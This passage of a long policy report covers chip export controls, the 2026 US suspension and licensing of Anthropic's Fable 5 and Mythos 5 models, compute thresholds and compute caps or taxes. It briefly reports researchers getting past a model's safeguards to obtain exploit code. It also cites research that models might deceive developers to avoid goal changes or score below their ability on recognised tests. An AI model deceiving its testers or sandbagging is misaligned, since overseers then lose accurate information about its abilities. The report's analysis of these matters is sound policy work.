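McGuire's figures are strong evidence about Chinese chipmaking, but they leave out rented chips, which were the fastest-growing part of China's supply until the November rule. Huawei has also brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960, which McGuire did not expect until late 2027. The claim that controls need time is hard to test without a date. Paul Triolo, whom the Asia Society article criticises for wanting looser controls, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If the compute gap widens through 2027 but Chinese models are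 still about seven months behind at the end of that year, McGuire's argument will look much weaker.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington is restricting an input that matters less than it used to. Developers now get large gains from better algorithms and running models more efficiently, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from having the best model. The article recommends combining several controls, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses advanced models, because evading all of them is harder than evading one. It is right that restricting chips alone can't hold China back indefinitely. But it also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and developers with more compute benefit from better algorithms too. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reaches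 a more modest conclusion from similar evidence. It compares the controls to the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, which delayed its targets without stopping them, and advises policymakers to aim only for delay.

Whether a delay of a few months is worth the lost sales depends on what happens during those months. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that strict controls make sense if AI far beyond human ability is close, because the first country to build it could gain a lasting advantage. If it is distant, the controls mainly cause American companies to lose their largest foreign market to Huawei. The article favours looser controls on the grounds that progress has reached a plateau and scaling "seems to have hit a wall".

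Results since the Brookings article do not support a plateau. Epoch AI's index shows the frontier rising steadily at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, more than twice the rate for models without such training. In CAISI's tests in April, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 4.5 times those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. The article also cites GLM-5 as proof that Chinese developers can build strong models entirely on Chinese chips, but Zhipu's successor to it may now be late partly because of limits on American chips abroad. The argument still holds that the value of controls depends on timing. Steady progress makes a short delay more valuable than Brookings assumed, though it does not show that superintelligence is near.

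## Licensing access to finished models

Compute thresholds and chip controls apply before or during training, and years can pass before anyone sees their effect on a model. Access licensing applies once the model exists, so officials can test it directly instead of guessing its ability from its training compute. But refusing a license doesn't make the model less capable. The weights stay on the developer's servers, where its staff can normally keep using them.

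In 2026 the United States controlled access to finished models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI models, so officials relied on export-control powers written for other purposes and on requests that developers had reason to take seriously.

### Who draws up the list

Under formal licensing, a developer breaks the law if it releases a model, or serves certain users, without permission. In a voluntary review, the developer shows the model to officials before release and is free to ignore their advice, though it will hesitate to do so if they have other ways to punish it.

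Developers also restrict models on their own initiative. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model, for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

A developer can drop its own restrictions whenever it likes. Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release of Mythos, but it released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. This version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block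 requests that look like hacking.

### Executive Order 14409

A week earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

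The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't base a licence requirement on that section, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Even the voluntary part has a compulsory element. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), said that a developer may decline to hand over its model but can't decline the NSA's label, which rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes this decision, though one might have expected a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026),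 from the law firm Cooley, contrasted the secret criteria with the EU's public ones. Secrecy has a practical advantage, because developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that keeping sensitive details about many models together in federal systems could attract attackers.

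### From the 12 June letter to the return of Fable 5

Neither the benchmark nor the review process existed when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had spent the preceding weeks testing its safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June.

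Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

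The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Administration officials said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). One official also told Axios that the administration had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

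On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, as could Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers early access to future models with important national-security capabilities and to the safeguards around them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards) quickly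 and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. If so, the government used the threat of a licence to get much of what developers had only been invited to offer under the June order. Spencer Fane's lawyers described the result as a ceasefire, and Bove (2026) calls it a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

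### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day as Anthropic's partial exemption. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that, at the government's request, the company first gave the models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organisations. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved customers one at a time, and calls the launch the first American frontier release with a government-managed access list.

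In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest of the models, had fallen below the company's "critical" level for cyber risk. Sol found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks. It objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that this "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

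No law forced OpenAI to agree, and there is no record of a threat against it. But two weeks earlier, according to the official quoted by Axios, another developer had refused a similar request and then received an order carrying criminal penalties. After that, the government's request to OpenAI was voluntary only in a limited sense.

In July, CNBC reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if the government makes requests and developers follow them.

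The administration finished its review framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish the text. By September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was calling for its publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan added that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, so mostly large companies knew the rules.

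*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for safety as well as diplomacy, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

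### Whether using a model is an export

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to a model that people use over the internet was new.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

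A harder problem is whether a user receives anything the law treats as an export. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

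Commerce's past guidance also suggests that it lacks the power to control remote access. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it advised that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The bill in Congress on remote access would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had this power.

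Commerce's best reply is distillation, because access to a model can gradually transfer part of what its weights contain. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Customers receive programs as object code, the form a computer runs, and a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

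This comparison is legally sound but somewhat understates the practical difference, because developers are already accused of distilling models on a large scale, while reverse engineering is slow and inefficient. Even so, distillation takes a huge number of exchanges, so it could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use much more easily than a ban on a single question from a Canadian programmer.

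The government could have used other legal theories, but all have problems. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any such items. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the sanctions law protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. The government would have a stronger case if a developer gave foreigners the model's weights, because that probably is a release of technology.

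In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires. Five days later Legion, an American legal-software company that employs Canadian programmers, sued to overturn the order. It told the court it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

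Legion dropped the case once the controls were lifted, so no judge ruled on the central question (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The legal arguments against the order look stronger than those for it, but a company with 90 minutes to comply will obey before it contests the order. By the time a court decides, the period that mattered to the government may be over.

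### Quick to work, hard to aim

The intermediate target of access licensing is who can use a model. If the model runs only on servers its developer controls, c in the earlier equations can be very high. Because of one letter to one company, what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product the same day. By contrast, the remote-access rule for chips gave data centres three months to apply for permission.

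Although Lutnick's wording restricted foreigners, Americans lost access too. Transformer argued that officials had intended this, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks, which supports that reading. So does the exemption of 26 June, which let foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Commerce therefore seems to have cared more about which organisations had access than about the nationality of individual users.

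A list of organisations is also easier to enforce than a nationality rule, because the developer already knows its business customers and, with around 20 of them, can check each one. Checking each user would be far harder if the model were open to the general public.

The government's security concern was serious. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned of models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. If someone had found a general way around Fable 5's safeguards, all of its users could have had that ability. There was also an argument for acting before officials were sure, since they can't undo an attack on a power grid the way they can lift an order after 18 days.

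The evidence for this emergency was much weaker. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, even its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. According to Anthropic, though, the government's testing body, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right about the report, the order withheld only what attackers could get elsewhere.

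Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had used no formal test or agreed threshold and had acted after the model was already on sale. It still accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic similarly wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak can't be the standard for recalling a model, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses and applying that standard would more or less stop new releases.

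Critics also questioned the motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A California judge found in August that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). This dispute doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out while the reasons for its order are secret.

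Secret criteria also make licensing harder for the government to use. As Lucas's argument implies, officials can't easily predict how developers will respond to rules the developers haven't seen. A developer that doesn't know the limit may block far more than officials want, or release a model and hope it complies. Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks more ordinary coding work, may be an example of such overblocking.

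### How much time a gate can buy

A restriction on one model is useful only while people can't get the same ability elsewhere:

time bought = the shorter of (how long the restriction lasts, how long until an equally capable model is available outside it)

Restricting a single company keeps a capability off the market only until its closest rival can offer the same. Anthropic introduced Mythos to its partners in early April 2026. By 26 June, roughly eleven weeks later, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with that early version on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. By this one measure, restricting Anthropic alone could not have kept that level of ability off the market much longer, which would explain why officials wanted OpenAI to hold back too.

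If the government restricts every American developer, it can withhold a capability only until models outside its control catch up. Outside testers estimate that lag at about four to eight months for 2026, so an ability that American companies locked away in April would have been available elsewhere between August and December. The lag may be longer for hacking, because Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. A restriction can also lengthen the lag, because rivals need to query a model to distil it.

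A 30-day review is shorter than any of these lags, so competitors would not catch up before it ended. The review is useful only if someone spends the month repairing software. The June order set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, and the White House launched it in mid-July. The restricted models are often the best tools for this work. The 12 June order was counterproductive in this respect because it cut off the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. An access list that admits defenders first makes better use of the same delay.

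Licensing can't control access to a model once its developer publishes the weights. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived, and Anthropic could withdraw it only because the model ran on servers the company could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, other people would have had plenty of copies by 12 June. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. No American licence covers a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 that people can run for themselves.

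Even for a hosted model, limits on the public version hold only as well as its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

A safeguard that stops most attempts can also fail against someone who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic expected the few answers that slipped past its new classifier to be too vague to help an attacker. But repeated attempts are still a risk, which is why the company also monitors use over time and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

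### Use inside the company

Executive Order 14409 leaves developers free to use their own models before anyone outside the company has access. The 12 June letter went further and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones. A company could therefore still use a restricted model to write software or help build the next model, which is the use that matters most to anyone trying to slow frontier development.

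A restriction on release might even encourage this. It doesn't take away any chips, so computing power that would have served customers becomes available for experiments and training. Developers already run their models on a large scale internally. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of A100 time, or the equivalent on other chips, using its own models to search for universal jailbreaks before the GPT-5.6 preview. At 30% of peak speed, this comes to:

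700,000 × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1% of GPT-4's estimated training compute, used on a single safety project. OpenAI would presumably have done this work without a government request, so the project shows that internal use can be large, but not that the restriction increased it.

However, if developers expected long restrictions on their strongest models, the lost sales would give them less reason to pay for training those models, unless internal use was worth the cost. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5's release, so the 18-day shutdown took up about a fifth of Fable 5's time as the company's newest public model. A full 30-day review would have taken up more than a third, although a developer can avoid much of that delay by starting the review while it is still finishing the model.

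So far there is no sign that developers have pulled back. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes another successor on general sale, at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI planned from the start to release GPT-5.6 widely within weeks. But both companies expected the restrictions to end soon, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how they would respond to permanent ones. There is also no good evidence on whether work has moved inside the companies, because developers don't publish how much of their computing power they use internally and nobody appears to have studied the effect.

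The White House has begun to ask for some oversight of this internal activity through a voluntary accord with six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 3 December it announced that by the end of 2026 each company would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could learn about a powerful model before its release, but a company that disagreed with the auditor's findings could legally keep using the model.

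## Rules that keep a threshold or licence in step with capability

Between 1994 and 2000, American officials raised the limit on computer exports to countries like China almost nineteenfold, in line with what manufacturers were about to sell. The EU's AI limit is still the 10^25 FLOP that lawmakers chose, although training methods have changed a great deal since. Researchers and lawyers have proposed keeping a limit useful for longer by changing how officials update it, changing what triggers it, or replacing it with a price.

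### Ways to update a limit

The simplest method is a scheduled review, in which the law requires officials to reconsider the threshold every year or two. It takes little beyond staff time and keeps the threshold from going out of date through neglect. But officials can simply accept whatever has already happened, as most central banks did when they overshot their money targets.

Delegated powers let officials change a threshold without a new law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It has not yet used this power to do so.

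American legislators would have to word an agency's power to update a threshold carefully. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A law that only told an agency to regulate "frontier models" could therefore expose every new threshold to a lawsuit. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that officials should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

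Automatic indexing puts a formula in the law, such as dividing the limit by three every year. Developers can plan around it, and nobody has to make a politically awkward decision. The formula is hard to choose because the estimates of algorithmic progress that *The Closing Window* cites range from 3- to 60-fold a year. After three years at the highest rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 4.6 × 10^19, which a single H100 could perform in less than two days.

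Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit using measurements instead of a forecast. Officials would maintain a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This method would track actual progress, but it needs reliable compute figures, which developers often don't publish. One model tuned to the tests could also lower the limit for everyone. None of the AI laws described earlier uses automatic indexing of either kind.

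### Fixed, indexed and relative limits compared

A relative threshold depends on the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a version in which a regulator could look up the largest run every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

Suppose the largest training run in year 0 uses 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP to reach. Each year, the largest run grows fivefold and training methods become three times as efficient. The indexed limit follows the compute needed to reach the dangerous capability, and the relative limit follows the size of the largest run.

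| Year | Fixed limit | Indexed limit | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

By year 3, a developer can train a model with the dangerous capability using a twenty-seventh of the compute at which the fixed limit applies. The indexed limit still covers that model, but also covers many other developers. Kumar and Manning count 4 notable models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Cutting the limit from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 then would have raised the number of covered models from 4 to between 19 and 54. The true increase would have been larger, because their database leaves out many smaller models.

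The relative limit has the opposite problem of being too loose. In year 3, a developer can use 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP without any extra duties. Because methods have improved over the three years, that much compute can do what would have taken about 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in year 0, more than 3,000 times what the dangerous capability originally needed.

The advantage of a threshold set relative to the largest training run is a steady workload, which would help an office as small as the European Commission's. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would grow from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. About 48 of those would be new in 2028. But they expected only 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, with no upward trend. The forecast extends patterns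 from 2017 to 2023, before developers began spending heavily on reasoning training, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

People who disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall often have different aims. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, which suits oversight of the leading developers. *The Closing Window* proposes lowering the threshold whenever developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. That approach suits attempts to stop a particular capability from spreading.

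A law could contain two compute limits, since one can't serve both purposes. A rising limit would carry the full duties, while a falling one would carry a light reporting duty tied to a specific danger, much as the 2023 American order had a separate limit for biological models. The falling limit would last only a short time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that officials have to monitor more and more compute as efficiency improves. In the paper's example, they would need to know about clusters of 100 H100s by year 3.

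*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests a trigger based on how fast a company's models are improving:

rate = (C_n − C_(n−k)) ÷ (t_n − t_(n−k))

C_n is the capability of the company's nth frontier model, t_n is the date the company released it or, ideally, finished training it, and k is how many models back the comparison goes. A company crosses the threshold if its rate of capability gain over at least three months is five times a baseline rate. If the baseline were the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the company would have to gain 17.5 points in three months. This threshold could reveal that AI systems had begun to speed up a company's own research, which a compute limit would not show. However, the company would already have the better models by then, and officials would depend on the company for the test scores of its unreleased models.

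### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler defend a two-stage filter in which models above a compute threshold must be tested and the developer's duties depend on the results. A model found harmless might need only a short report, while one that could break into computer networks would need strict security. This deals with the main fault of an ageing compute threshold, that it puts heavy duties on models that are no longer exceptional. But someone has to pay for the tests and find enough qualified people to run them. The EU's right to object is a partial version of this filter, since a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can be released from the resulting duties on the basis of benchmark results.

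Bommasani and colleagues note, however, that a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but learns its test results only after developing it and its effects on society only after releasing it. Duties that matter during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, therefore have to depend on compute, while decisions about release can wait for test results.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between strong models once most of them score near the top. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition despite the wide gap between them overall, so a regulator that assigned duties by that score would have treated the two models almost alike. Officials have to keep writing harder tests and keep some of them private.

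A model may also behave differently during a test than it does in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite preliminary experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but note that researchers dispute whether this predicts ordinary behaviour. A model that could recognise a test might score below its ability. Testers will also underestimate a model if they give it fewer tools or less time than an attacker would.

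Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. Compulsory tests for every model above a compute limit mostly solve this, but a developer that runs its own tests could still choose easy ones, which is a good argument for outside testers.

The first stage can also miss models. *Beyond Training* cites work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability below a compute limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. A two-stage law therefore needs a power, like the Commission's, to cover individual models that the compute limit missed.

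### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would move the trigger from the model to the company. In their sample wording, published by the Carnegie Endowment, the law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count only spending on compute.

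A company trigger would cover small models from big developers. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP. A company trigger also avoids arguments about how to apply a compute threshold. One is whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. Another is whether a small model should be regulated if it uses a better design produced by a regulated model. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently.

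Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff, or use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company could have to report new capabilities and safety tests regularly and before any major decision likely to add capability or risk, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model became a new one.

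A developer could try to split its spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They have no good answer to the more serious problem that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier.

Bommasani and colleagues also caution against general measures of company size. Headcount, for example, could exempt an influential developer such as DeepSeek and catch a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would not catch the second company, but it could still exempt an influential developer. It also goes out of date as better methods and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of a given capability. At the rates used earlier, that cost falls about 59-fold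 in three years, so a company could eventually match today's leaders while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, so their trigger is better for watching those companies than for stopping the spread of a capability.

No AI law yet uses research spending in this way, but California already applies its full duties only to developers that exceed both a compute limit and a revenue limit. A rule that requires both spares more harmless developers than a rule that requires either one, but it also misses more dangerous ones.

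Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, lean towards covering a system if it meets any one of several criteria. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They suggest additional triggers for narrow systems that do badly on general benchmarks but are dangerous in one field. Technically skilled officials could quickly exempt developers that the rules covered unnecessarily.

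Their definition would probably have covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which was less than a year behind the best model, although its estimated training compute is less than half the EU limit. But which models a time-based definition covers depends on the speed of progress. If the best score rises 14 points a year, models within 14 points of the best qualify. If progress slows to 5 points a year, only models within 5 points qualify, even though none of the others has become safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that compute and revenue thresholds are easier to administer and let companies predict whether a rule will cover them.

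### Prices and quantities

A government that wants less frontier training, and not just more information about it, could cap compute or tax it. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when each is better. As in Poole's result on interest rates and the money stock, the answer depends on which surprises matter most.

Suppose developers already do q units of training. One more unit is worth a + u − vq to them and does h₀ + hq of harm to everyone else. Here v is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as q grows, h is how quickly its harm rises, and u is a change in demand that the regulator can't see in advance.

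Under a cap, training doesn't respond to the surprise. Under a tax, developers train until another unit is worth exactly the tax, so training changes by u/v. The ideal change is u/(v + h), which lies between the two. The cap therefore misses the ideal by u/(v + h) and the tax misses it by h/v times as much. Since losses grow with the square of the miss:

loss under the tax ÷ loss under the cap = (h/v)²

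The tax does four times as much damage as the cap if harm rises twice as steeply as value falls, and a quarter as much if harm rises half as steeply. This assumes straight-line relationships and a regulator that sets both instruments correctly for average demand.

Nobody has measured either slope, but they determine whether a cap or a tax works better when demand for training jumps, for example after a rush of investment. If each additional unit of training is much more dangerous than the last, allowing the increase is a serious mistake, and a cap prevents it. If every unit does about the same harm, a tax equal to that harm works at any level of training, while a cap blocks training worth more than the harm it does. People who expect AI to become uncontrollable above some level of capability should therefore prefer a cap, and people mainly worried about harms that grow steadily with compute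 should prefer a tax.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes that a regulator cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could buy and sell. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 2, so developers would save money by improving their safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

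Christoph finds the EU's carbon market encouraging. It began in 2005 with too many permits, and their price crashed, but regulators tightened the cap. The emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, partly because of other climate policies.

The comparison with carbon is weak in an important respect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whatever its source, while a hundred training runs of 10^25 FLOP are not equivalent to one of 10^27. Trading would probably move permits to the richest developers, so the largest run could keep growing under a fixed total unless each run also had a ceiling. The regulator would also have to set the multiplier before training, when there is no finished model to evaluate, so it would have to rely on the developer's safeguards and earlier models. Better methods would weaken the cap every year unless the regulator lowered it, and would weaken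 a tax per FLOP in the same way. Christoph acknowledges that high-stakes runs are hard to define, that developers might split them up, and that government surveillance is a danger. No government is known to have tried permits or a tax for AI training.

### International caps

A cap in one country may move training to another. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a legal ceiling on training backed by chip controls. They cite two figures common in regulatory proposals, an initial limit of 10^25 FLOP per run and 10^20 operations per second per cluster. A cluster at that speed would need about 100,000 H100s. Running at 30% of peak speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than four days, so the cluster limit could not by itself enforce the limit on runs.

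A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would also rule out a repeat of GPT-4's training, but better methods would gradually weaken it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to revise the ceiling regularly.

Belfield's plan is more gradual. It starts with national rules for runs above 10^26 FLOP, which could later include government approval before training begins. An international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check that countries enforce their rules. Under a further agreement, only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

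This could work without every country, because few companies can supply the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the United States would have to hold back its own developers, and China would have to join or remain unable to train at the frontier. Beijing's resistance to buying H200s suggests that access to American chips now gives China less reason to join than it did when Belfield wrote in 2024. He says his plan would be much less convincing if better algorithms or distributed training made huge clusters unnecessary. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) is more sceptical of governing frontier development at all, arguing that the problem of verification makes enforcement fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian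 and military uses. No group of countries has agreed to a cap on training compute.

### Published criteria, appeals and feedback

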